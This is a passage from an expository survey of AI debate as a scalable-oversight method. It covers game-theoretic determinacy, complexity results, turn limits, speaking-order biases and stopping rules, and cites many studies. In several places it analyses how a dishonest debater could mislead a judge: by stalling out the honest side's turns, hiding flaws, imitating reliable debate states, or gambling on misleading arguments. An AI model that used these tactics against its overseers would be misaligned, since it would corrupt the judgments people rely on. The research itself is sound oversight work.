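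A debater's main task is to answer every objection, which is similar to Clinton's task. Asher and colleagues say a player must do this to win. Each attack puts the player behind until they reply, and another attack may follow, so Prakken's current winner can keep changing. Asher and colleagues note that a player can fail the condition "unjustly" if the conversation stops right after an attack, and that most observers would want the player to have a right to reply.

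For goals that no prefix decides, Asher and colleagues suggest that the Jury look for evidence of a winning strategy. Clinton kept returning to the economy despite many distractions, which suggests that he could have continued. Such evidence is a weaker basis for a verdict than a prefix that decides the outcome, because a player who has handled every attack so far may not handle the next.

Their model of the Jury gives each turn a score:

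(coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × possibility

Coherence is 1 if the turn fits the conversation and −1 if it doesn't, and responsiveness is scored the same way on whether the turn addresses the opponent's last turn. Consistency is 1 until the player contradicts himself and 0 from then on. Credibility is the Jury's probability that the player is of a "good" type, and it falls with every successful attack. Possibility is 1 while the player can still reach his goal and 0 once he can't. To win, a player must keep his average score above ½ in the long run.

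A long-run average does not depend on the first hundred turns, so no finite series of good turns can make a win certain. But a loss can become certain, because every turn scores 0 once any of the last three factors has fallen to 0 for good. Asher and colleagues use this to explain the 1988 vice-presidential debate, in which Dan Quayle compared his experience in Congress with John Kennedy's. His opponent, Lloyd Bentsen, replied, "Senator, you're no Jack Kennedy." Quayle called the remark unfair but did not rebut it. In the model, his credibility drops to 0 and he loses whatever he says later. Asher and colleagues admit that a better model would give him a chance to recover, and that theirs doesn't yet allow for a player who successfully withdraws a contradiction.

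Whether a prefix is decided also depends on which statements are possible. *Infinite games with uncertain moves* (Asher and Paul, 2013) studies a player who doesn't know all of her opponent's possible moves. Asher and Paul prove that a winning condition that is open over the moves she knows about may not be open over the full set, because at every prefix the opponent may still have an unforeseen move that takes the play outside it. A closed condition remains closed. They suggest that Dan Quayle might have won his 1988 debate with Lloyd Bentsen if he had planned for the unexpected.

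A judge can make the same mistake about a debate. The vacation debate could look decided after turn 3 only because the judge's list of possible replies left out expedited passport service.

Judges can also disagree about a prefix that is missing nothing. Asher and colleagues point out that the prosecutor beat Bronston if he needed only an answer that Bronston could later take back, but lost if he needed a firm one. In another of their examples, a reporter asks Cullen Sheehan, a US senator's spokesman, whether somebody else had bought suits for the senator. Sheehan says that the senator has reported every gift he ever received, and repeats that sentence in reply to every follow-up question. *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) describes how one jury could hear an evasion and another an indirect answer, depending on how much each trusted Sheehan beforehand.

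The Jury's score is difficult to apply to real transcripts for a related reason. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) studied 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials, including O. J. Simpson's. They found that a speaker's credibility and remaining chance of winning are mostly not directly observable, so they had people annotate more visible features, such as whether an answer was relevant. Measures based on these annotations predicted the outcome of an exchange well but not perfectly. The language models they tested were generally weak at judging which answers helped a witness. Larger models agreed more closely with the human annotators, but models trained to reason at length often did worse. In one example, GPT-4o judged that an evasive answer had hurt a witness when it had helped her.

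### One maximum length for every debate

Suppose every possible play of a game is decided at some point, but some take longer than others. If each turn has only finitely many possible statements, one turn limit is long enough for all of them.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. If no limit is long enough, there are undecided prefixes of every length, and so infinitely many of them.
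2. Every shorter part of an undecided prefix, counted from the start, is undecided too, because once a prefix is decided it stays decided.
3. There are only finitely many possible first statements, so infinitely many of the undecided prefixes must begin with the same one. Pick that statement.
4. Among those prefixes, infinitely many must share a second statement. Pick that one too, and continue in the same way forever.
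5. The result is an infinite play that is undecided at every turn, although we assumed that every play is decided at some point.

This is a *compactness* argument, which shows that if each play has its own limit, a single limit holds for all of them. Asher and Paul cite the equivalent fact that, with finitely many possible moves, a condition is both open and closed exactly when a finite list of prefixes defines it. The length of the longest prefix on the list is a limit that holds for every play.

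The argument can fail if a turn has infinitely many possible statements. Suppose Alice opens by naming any whole number *n*, and the winner is decided *n* turns later. Every play is decided eventually, but no limit on the number of turns covers all of them. A language model with a maximum statement length avoids this problem because it has finitely many possible statements. With 100,000 possible tokens (the pieces of text that make up a statement) and 500 tokens per statement, there are 10<sup>2500</sup>. However, the proof doesn't show how many turns the limit has to allow, and the debate could be far longer than any judge would read.

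The result also doesn't help with a goal such as answering every objection, because some plays are never decided under that goal. A designer can still impose a limit of, say, six turns, so that every debate has a winner by the sixth. But this changes the goal to answering every objection by turn six, and whether a debater meets it may depend on who speaks last.

Giving later turns less weight is another way to reach a verdict in finite time. Asher, Hunter and Paul, in *Games in linguistics*, report that a Jury that discounts later turns can always pick a winner in a zero-sum game. To see why, suppose that each turn can change the lead by at most 1 point before weighting, and that the weights are 1, δ, δ², and so on, for some δ between 0 and 1. After *n* turns, the rest of the conversation can change the lead by at most

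δ<sup>*n*</sup> + δ<sup>*n*+1</sup> + δ<sup>*n*+2</sup> + … = δ<sup>*n*</sup>/(1 − δ).

A prefix settles the outcome once the lead is larger than the most the remaining turns could change it. If the discount factor δ is ½, a lead of more than 1/16 is safe after five turns. Every lead eventually becomes safe this way, except that it may never do so in a debate that would end in an exact tie.

Discounting later turns lets the Jury reach a verdict sooner, but it gives less weight to the replies that are supposed to expose a false claim. With δ = ½, the first turn counts as much as all later turns together, so a strong opening can survive even a perfect rebuttal.

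### Does a known last turn ruin a debate?

Asher and colleagues argue that people with opposing interests must behave as if their conversation had no fixed end. In their example, Justin asks his partner Janet whether she has been seeing her former boyfriend Valentino. She has, but she replies that Valentino has mononucleosis, which is true and suggests that she hasn't. If this were certain to be the last turn, she would do better to lie outright or refuse to answer, because she would face no consequences. The other speaker can foresee this and so has no reason to cooperate on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Asher and colleagues conclude that no exchange should occur if the last turn is foreseeable. They add that even a Jury would not explain why people converse as they do.

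This argument does not carry over to AI debate. If it did, a fixed length would be a serious mistake, since both debaters would know which turn was the last. Asher and colleagues compare Janet's refusal to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A known last round can destroy that shared gain. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no shared gain to lose, and neither relies on the other's goodwill. They speak because they may persuade the judge. In the three-turn debate about Alaska, Alice can use backward induction to choose what to say, but it gives her no reason to keep silent.

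Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate with a known end that works well. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below some large number. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks out a wrong half, Alice divides it in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a range of a million numbers. The judge then checks whether that number is prime, so Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

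The last turn does no harm when the judge can check the final claim. When the judge can't, a false claim made on that turn can mislead the judge because nobody can refute it. The earlier turns can still be useful, because a debater who lies on one of them risks exposure in the next reply. But they have little influence on the verdict if the judge readily believes whatever comes last. Experiments have measured how far real judges do this.

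A limited exchange can also be too short to expose an evasive debater. Asher and colleagues point out that the reporters could not have successfully attacked Sheehan with only one question and one follow-up. His first reply could pass for an answer, and the evasion became obvious only through repetition.

### Simultaneous turns and unreliable judges

The determinacy theorems above assume that players take turns, that each sees all earlier moves, and that every transcript has one fixed winner. AI debates often break these assumptions. Irving and colleagues therefore describe good play in terms of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Their reasons are that debaters may speak simultaneously and that a model of limited capacity may play as if some information were hidden from it.

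Suppose Alice and Bob write their statements at the same time. Alice rests her case on the price or the weather, and Bob prepares an attack on one or the other. The judge is unreliable, so each combination gives Alice only a probability of winning:

| | Bob attacks the price | Bob attacks the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues from price | 20% | 80% |
| Alice argues from weather | 90% | 30% |

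Neither debater has a winning strategy. If Bob knew which argument Alice would choose, he would attack it, so she should choose at random. If she picks each argument with probability 1/2, she wins 55% of debates whichever attack he chooses, since (20 + 90)/2 = 55 and (80 + 30)/2 = 55. Bob can hold her to 55% by attacking the price with probability 5/12 and the weather with probability 7/12. A plan that chooses at random like this is a *mixed strategy*, and the 55% is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game for two players has such a value.

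An unreliable judge alone does not make it necessary for the debaters to randomise. If they take turns and see each other's statements, backward induction still works, but it assigns each point in the debate a probability that Alice will win, rather than a definite winner. Alice chooses the statement that maximises this probability on her turns, and Bob chooses the one that minimises it on his. At the start of the game, Alice's probability of winning might be 75%, for example.

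If the judge leaves each debater some chance of winning after every transcript, no prefix guarantees a win, and even the full transcript does not settle the result until the judge rules. A designer who wants to stop the debate early has to consider how much further statements could change each debater's probability of winning.

In a determined game, one side has a winning strategy, but it may not be the truthful side. For example, if the last speaker always wins, the game is determined but the truth is irrelevant. In their PSPACE theorem, Irving and colleagues avoid this by choosing a judge whose verdicts fit the problem, so that optimal play gives the correct answer. With human judges, the truthful side wins only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

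In the three-turn debate, a single wrong verdict can reverse the result. Suppose Alaska is the right answer and the judge's only mistake is to reject Alice's evidence about the rain. Bob can then win after either opening, by objecting to the hotels or to the rain, so he has a winning strategy for the wrong answer. If the judge had instead rejected her evidence about the flights, Alice could still have won by opening with the weather, even though either mistake affects just one transcript in eight.

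## Judging the completed transcript

A completed transcript follows only one line of argument, although the reasons for an answer may branch into thousands of objections and replies. How well the transcript rule works therefore depends on how much that line reveals about the unexplored branches.

### One line of argument for the whole tree

Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on all the ways the game could continue, and there are too many for anyone to examine. But if two masters play on from that opening, even a novice can count the final score, and the result is evidence about the opening.

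The record of a completed game between masters is evidence because the moves they rejected also shaped the game. Debaters who plan by backward induction choose their moves in the same way. Bob avoids any answer to which Alice has a winning reply, and Alice makes the objection that she expects to hurt him most. If Bob suggests a trip to Bali and Alice objects over the passport but doesn't mention the beaches, she probably had nothing damaging to say about them.

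How much the judge can infer depends on how well the debaters search. Suppose half of Alice's answers are right, and she always wins with a right answer. If Bob finds the fatal flaw in 90% of her wrong answers, then in 100 debates she wins 50 times with a right answer and 5 times with a wrong one, so one in eleven of her wins is undeserved. If Bob finds only half of the flaws, one in three of her wins is undeserved.

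Planning can affect who wins a debate even when the evidence stays the same. In *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test*, Aryan (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play the prosecutor, the defence and the judge in simulated trials of a fictional case, with the same evidence against the suspect each time. The prosecutor won 27% of 100 trials when it asked simple questions without planning, and 64% of another 100 when it tried out ten simulated conversations before choosing a question.

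Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, which developers can arrange by using two copies of one model. Equal strength doesn't make their tasks equally hard, because a flaw can be much easier to hide than to find.

A single line of argument also suffices only if the judge treats one exposed flaw as decisive. If Alice gives five reasons in Irving and colleagues' game, Bob needs to refute only one, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. If Bob had to answer all five, the debate would have to follow every branch. Judges may find this rule hard to accept, especially if Alice's other reasons are emotionally convincing. The rule also works badly when she has combined many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that she then state her confidence in each piece, so that Bob can attack a piece only if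 she has overstated her confidence in it.

### What longer debates can settle

Complexity theory describes precisely what the judge gains from each extra turn. We model the judge as a program *H* whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone.

One statement from Alice lets the judge settle some questions they couldn't settle alone. If the question is whether any trip costs less than $1,000, Alice names one and the judge checks the price. With two statements, the judge can check that a destination is the best, because Alice names it and Bob wins if he can name a better one. A third statement lets Alice reveal a hidden flaw in Bob's choice, such as the passport problem.

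| Statements | Condition for Alice to have a winning strategy | Class of problems | Comparable way of training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Learning from answers that people supply |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning, with people judging the answers |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | A game of two turns |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | A game of *n* turns |
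| A number that grows as a fixed power of the question's length | The same, with *n* growing | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

Nobody has proved that each class contains problems the one above it lacks, but most computer scientists expect so.

The last row is Irving and colleagues' theorem. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge program that makes optimal play yield the correct answer. Their proof relies on a textbook result that every such problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one in the table. To see why so few turns are enough, suppose a program's memory, including its place in the code, fits into *s* bits:

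1. The memory has at most 2<sup>*s*</sup> possible states, so a program that stops at all must stop within 2<sup>*s*</sup> steps.
2. Alice claims that the program ends with the answer yes, and states what its memory contained halfway through.
3. If her claim is false, she has made a false claim about the first half of the run or the second. Bob picks the half he disputes.
4. Alice states what the memory contained in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way.
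5. After *s* halvings, a single step of the program is left, and the judge checks it.

With 100 bits of memory, the program could run for more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps, but the debate needs only about 100 halvings. Each memory state Alice reports is 100 bits long.

The theorem assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. They don't expect anyone to train models that solve every problem in PSPACE. The halving method also fails for processes that involve chance. Alice could claim that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, and a judge who checks only one toss would have no reason to object, since any single toss may well land heads. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play that version.

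### Counting the primes up to 16

The prime-counting debate uses the same halving method. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
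| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime and 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks whether each pair of counts adds up to the count above it and whether 9 is prime. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have traced it the same way.

Bob could still have lost this debate by disputing the wrong half. Alice's count of four for the range 1–8 is correct, so she could have defended it truthfully to the end and won even though her total was false.

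For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes about 100 halvings. The best method known to Irving and colleagues for counting the primes directly would take roughly 2<sup>50</sup> (over a thousand trillion) steps.

### When the turns run out

The prime-counting debate always ends at a fact the judge can check, because the debaters know in advance how many halvings they need. In most debates, they don't know how many turns the question requires, so the turn limit may be too low.

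Kovařík and Carey study a model in which the debaters can only reveal true facts, one per turn, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from each. If each debater has *N* turns and the question depends on at most *N* facts, the honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. If the question depends on even one more fact, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose Alice correctly says that all ten bridges on a route are open. The judge initially thinks each bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Each debater has four turns. Alice shows that four of the bridges are open, while Bob talks about other things and says nothing false. Six bridges remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that all ten are open at 1/2<sup>6</sup>, or 1/64, and declares Bob the winner.

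A debater can also use up the other side's turns. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to defeat the honest debater's case, and the honest debater must spend a turn on another fact that shows why it doesn't. If Alice mentions that a volcano has erupted in Indonesia, Bob has to explain that it is nowhere near Bali. Some objections take several turns to answer, so a debater with enough of them can keep the honest side answering until the debate reaches its turn limit.

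### Winning by showing that nobody can know yet

Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by proving that the question can't be settled in the turns available. A debater that didn't have to prove this could avoid any difficult question by claiming ignorance.

A game that may last longer than the debate illustrates the proposal. Alice says that nobody can establish the winner within 100 moves. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he doesn't, and both have played well, the result depends on moves beyond the limit.

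Alice has to show that the long continuations of the game matter, not just that they are possible. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last over 10<sup>47</sup>.

A small game shows the difference: Alice wants a high final score and Bob wants a low one. Bob claims he can hold the score to 4 or less, and the debate allows only two moves, one each.

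- In the first version, Alice moves left or right. If she moves left, Bob can end the game with a score of 4. If she moves right, he can end it with a score of 2. He could also let the game continue, but he has no need to. Two moves prove his claim, so Alice can't win by pleading ignorance.
- In the second version, Alice has a move after which Bob can either end the game at 10 or let her choose between 3 and 5. He will let her choose, and she will pick 5, so his claim is false. But the debate stops before her choice. Alice can still win it by showing that two moves don't establish his claim, because the only way he could finish in time gives a score of 10.

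What counts as proof is less clear in ordinary debates. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Irving and colleagues say that Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If the judge accepts such pleas too easily, debate becomes useless, but the designer will notice because debaters will plead ignorance all the time. The opposite failure is harder to detect. If debaters confidently answer questions that nobody can settle, and their opponents can't prove that nobody can settle them, the transcripts may look normal.

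### Calling a draw

A designer could instead let the judge call a draw. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, giving each debater half a point keeps the game zero-sum in effect, because whatever one gains the other still loses. Each debater would also average half a point if an undecided judge tossed a coin, so a draw removes some random noise from the training signal. The user also learns that the debate settled nothing. However, a judge who leans slightly towards the right answer may call a draw and waste that information.

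*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, by Kovařík, objects to penalizing both debaters for leaving the judge confused, even though the penalty might seem to encourage clear arguments. Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

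Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she stays silent about a flaw. If she points it out, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused; otherwise, her chance of winning is 55%. If confusion leads to a draw, worth half a point, she gets 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 points on average by pointing out the flaw, more than the 0.5 she gets by staying silent. If confusion means that both debaters lose, she gets only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so she does better to hide the flaw. Bob also prefers that she stay silent, so this rule gives both debaters a reason to avoid difficult subjects, even though the judge needs them to expose each other's mistakes. Kovařík sees the same danger in rewarding both debaters when both propose good solutions.

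A third option is to decide in advance who wins an undecided debate. In Aryan's model of a criminal trial, the defence wins if the judge reaches no verdict by the final stage, in keeping with the presumption of innocence. The prosecution then loses exactly what the defence gains, so neither side has a reason to hold back against the other. But the favoured side can win by stalling, as Bob did with the ten bridges. A designer who uses debate to catch dangerous answers could let the critic win undecided debates, but this would also reject many good answers that take a long time to defend.

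### The advantage of the last word

Even a debate with enough turns ends with one side's statement. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of speaking order in a game about images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. In games with four pixels in all, where the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it went second and 51.0% when it went first. When the liar had to name one false digit before the game, the honest player won 86.7% going second and 83.8% going first, so the advantage of going second shrank from about 17 percentage points to 3.

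In 2025, Carro and colleagues found that their AI judge was biased towards the second speaker in sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was the pairing of the strongest debater with the weakest. The judge's own opinions seem to have mattered more than speaking order, because on average it chose the same side of a question in 85.9% of the sequential debates.

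Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, and inferred that the second speaker's extra chance to reply was unimportant. But average accuracy can stay the same even if speaking order affects who wins. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in simultaneous debates, and speaking last adds 10 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. In sequential debates, the judge will be right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If both orders are equally common, average accuracy is still 70%.

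The advantage may even go to the first speaker, whose account can shape how a judge understands everything that follows. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read and judged one six-turn debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. They therefore sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether that speaker was right or wrong.

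However, there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each. The first speakers may have had the more believable suspects. Ruling this out would require running each story in both orders.

Judges can also favour a side because of its position on the page rather than its turn in the debate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), most AI judges favoured whichever of two chatbot answers they saw first, though these were not debates. Judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tended to pick answer A over answer B even after the researchers swapped the arguments. Labels can matter too, but in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 still favoured the side arguing for the motion after the researchers had shuffled the labels.

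Since the direction varies, a designer has to measure the effect for their particular judge and type of debate. Kovařík and Carey recommend reversing the speaking order and comparing the results. They prove that, in their model, a large difference means a large possible error. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of these estimates must be 20 points or more from the truth. In an extreme case, the debate is about whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is on if an odd number of its switches are up. If the judge assumes that nearly all the switches are down, each debater can reverse the judge's confident opinion by revealing another switch that is up.

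A small difference between the results of the two speaking orders doesn't guarantee that the judge is accurate. In the debate about the ten bridges, the judge arrives at 1/64 whoever speaks first, and is badly wrong both times. The order also makes no difference in Kovařík and Carey's model when every argument is independent evidence, as in a list of pros and cons, because each debater presents its strongest points.

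### Removing the advantage

The usual remedy is to have both debaters write at once. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), only the first round is simultaneous, which stops either side from tailoring its opening to the other's. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous debates may be noisier and harder for models to learn, since the best strategy may involve choosing arguments at random. When the final round is simultaneous, either debater can also make a false claim in it without being rebutted.

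Simultaneous statements still appear one after the other on the page, so experimenters can show the judge the same debate twice, swapping the order of the two sides' statements within each round. Carro and colleagues did this in 2025, which required 24 judgments for the 12 simultaneous debates on each question. They couldn't do it with the sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers.

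Judging each debate with the answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that it is worth it. In their 2024 study, using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and only slightly reduced the variation between results. They suggest judging each debate once, with the order chosen at random. This works well for training, where the errors can average out over many debates. It helps less when someone needs to check one particular answer, because that debate is judged in only one order.

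Another easy option is to reverse the order from one round to the next, though one statement still has to come last. Carro and colleagues (2026) did this with the comments of a panel of AI judges discussing a debate, so that each judge had the same average position.

For sequential debates, Irving and colleagues suggest holding two, with each debater opening one. The judge reads both and decides who did better overall. This treats the debaters equally, but the judge has to read and remember twice as much, which is a serious drawback if the judge is struggling to follow even one debate.

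Irving and colleagues' last suggestion comes from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for the first player's advantage. A similar correction in debate would require the judge to give scores, and they were unsure how to ask for them. The judge could assign a probability to each answer, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. If second speakers receive 55% on average, the designer could move 5 percentage points from the second speaker to the first in every debate. This correction is right only on average, so it will reverse some close verdicts that were correct.

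Scores also discourage reckless gambles. A losing Go player may start a reckless fight because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. A losing debater may gamble on a misleading argument for the same reason. If the reward depends on the score, the debater has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its expected score.

### Transcripts too long to follow

Most of these remedies assume that the judge can follow the whole transcript. Irving and colleagues argue that even a judge who can follow only a sliding window of three statements can solve every problem in PSPACE, provided that each statement's length is polynomial in the length of the question.

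To check Alice's third split in the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge needs to know only that she claimed two primes between 9 and 12, that she then claimed one in each half, and which half Bob disputed. The judge checks each step against the one before in this way, and finally checks whether 9 is prime. Go works similarly, because the board shows everything that matters about the moves so far. An amateur can check that each move is legal and then count the score.

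The method requires each statement to repeat whatever later steps will need. This is easy with a count or a board position, but a policy debate has nothing comparable. If Bob concedes something in statement 5 that becomes important in statement 80, someone has to keep repeating it. The debaters may disagree about what exactly he conceded, and by then the judge can no longer see the original statement.

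Irving and colleagues also consider a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may be able to check its logic without understanding its terms. For example, if an object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the object is unique. Alice can't keep moving her objection to earlier pages, because she has said where the first mistake is.

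Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this procedure. One debater might slip in an inference that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, and the other might miss it. They add that judging through a window feels less natural to people and may lead to more errors, so the theoretical result doesn't show that a human judge could judge this way reliably.

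## Ending a debate early

A judge who struggles with long transcripts may want to end a debate as soon as the answer seems clear. This saves reading time and, in training, computing time. But the verdict may then rest on a point that the other debater was about to answer.

Most designers fix a debate's length in advance. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building AI judges, puts the usual length at three to five rounds, after which the judge reads the whole transcript. A designer could instead let the judge stop the debate once it is confident, or let a debater resign.

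Irving and colleagues chose resignation, in which the debater who is behind gives up once it expects no further statement to help. A turn limit ends the debate if neither side resigns. They reject stopping when the judge feels able to decide, because the judge may feel sure only because it hasn't heard the next point, as after turns 2 and 3 of the vacation debate. The debater who is behind has a better idea of what is missing, since it knows what it would say next. It can still overlook a good reply, so a resignation doesn't prove that the winner would have been the same however the debate continued.

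### Judges who choose when to stop

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human judges decided when each debate ended. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge had not seen. They argued over a hard comprehension question with one right and one wrong answer:

1. The judge says how likely each answer seems before reading any arguments.
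2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, of which at most 250 may be quotations from the story.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge is 90% sure, and judges this sure are right 90% of the time. Stopping now gives an expected score of 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. If another round would leave the judge 95% sure of one answer or the other, the expected score rises to −0.29, or −0.34 after the penalty, so the judge should continue. Under this formula, a judge should stop when another round is unlikely to add much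 information, and stopping at 90% confidence is often too soon.

Judges ended the 154 debates after 2.7 rounds on average and were right 84% of the time. When they questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they took 4.0 rounds and were right 74% of the time. With GPT-4 as both debaters, they took 3.8 rounds and were right 78% of the time. The researchers did not run the same debates at a fixed length, so these results don't show whether letting judges decide when to stop helped.

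The researchers also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. These are only about six and two debates, and judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates that they got right. But there is other evidence that judges felt sure too soon. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

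Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the opposite problem with an AI judge in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They used GPT-3.5 for the debaters and the judge, on 100 easier questions from the same collection. After each round, the judge had to start its response with a marker for "continue" or "vote" and end it with a probability for each answer. They allowed at most five rounds and asked the judge to use as few as possible without giving up much accuracy. In the fifth round, they reminded it to vote.

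The judge nearly always continued to the fifth round, so in practice the debates had a fixed length. Its probabilities moved clearly towards one answer only after the reminder. The demand for a verdict may have caused the shift, rather than anything the debaters said in the fifth round. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer judge would follow the same instructions.

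### Automatic stopping rules

Recent researchers use statistical tests and trained moderators to decide when to end a debate, in place of the instruction to stop when ready. Most of these researchers study cooperative debates, in which models revise their answers after reading each other's and don't have to defend a particular side.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald designed for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, an AI judge scores how far the models agree, from 0 to 1. A program adds log(*f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*)) to a running total, where *s* is the score, *f*₁ is the distribution of scores in debates that have usefully converged, and *f*₀ is the distribution in debates that haven't. If the designer accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, the debate ends when the total rises above log(0.95/0.05),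 about 2.94, or falls below −2.94. In one of Morandi's examples, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate after one round, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing.

Morandi tried the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school mathematics problems, debates lasted 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97.0% accuracy. Five-round debates reached 99.0% but needed about four times as many model calls. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds because the judge's scores did not indicate whether the models had agreed on the right answer. Morandi considers this a useful warning that the scores are uninformative. Debaters with assigned sides are not supposed to agree, so a designer would have to use the judge's confidence to decide when to stop, after checking that judges are right more often when they are confident.

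Hu, Wan and colleagues (*Meta-Moderator*, 2026) trained a model to decide after each round whether to continue the debate or stop and give an answer. During training, it earned a reward for stopping if at least one debater had already proposed the correct answer, or for continuing if none had, and a further reward if its own answer was correct. With two small Llama models as debaters, training raised the moderator's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61.6% to 67.2%. With Qwen models, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.8%. The same reward would fail in a debate between assigned sides, because one debater proposes the correct answer from the start and the moderator would learn to stop at once.

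*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) offers a way to limit the risk of acting on a wrong answer. After each round, a program finds earlier debates that had reached a similar state and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the probability that the current answer is correct. The debate stops once this estimate is high enough. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability of acting on a wrong answer stays below a limit that the designer chooses. One assumption is that similar states are about equally reliable. A dishonest debater could undermine this assumption by learning to imitate the states in which earlier debates went well.

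In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) stop a discussion among several AI judges once the pattern of their verdicts barely changes between rounds.

Stopping a debate early may reduce accuracy only slightly if the later rounds add little. In a pilot study for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models debated 50 hard science questions, and most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a score for agreement with the correct labels rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.73 after three rounds, then fell to 0.72 after five.

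More argument can also make a judge less accurate. In one of Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before reading the debates to 78.9% afterwards, though the fall could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

### One hundred debates

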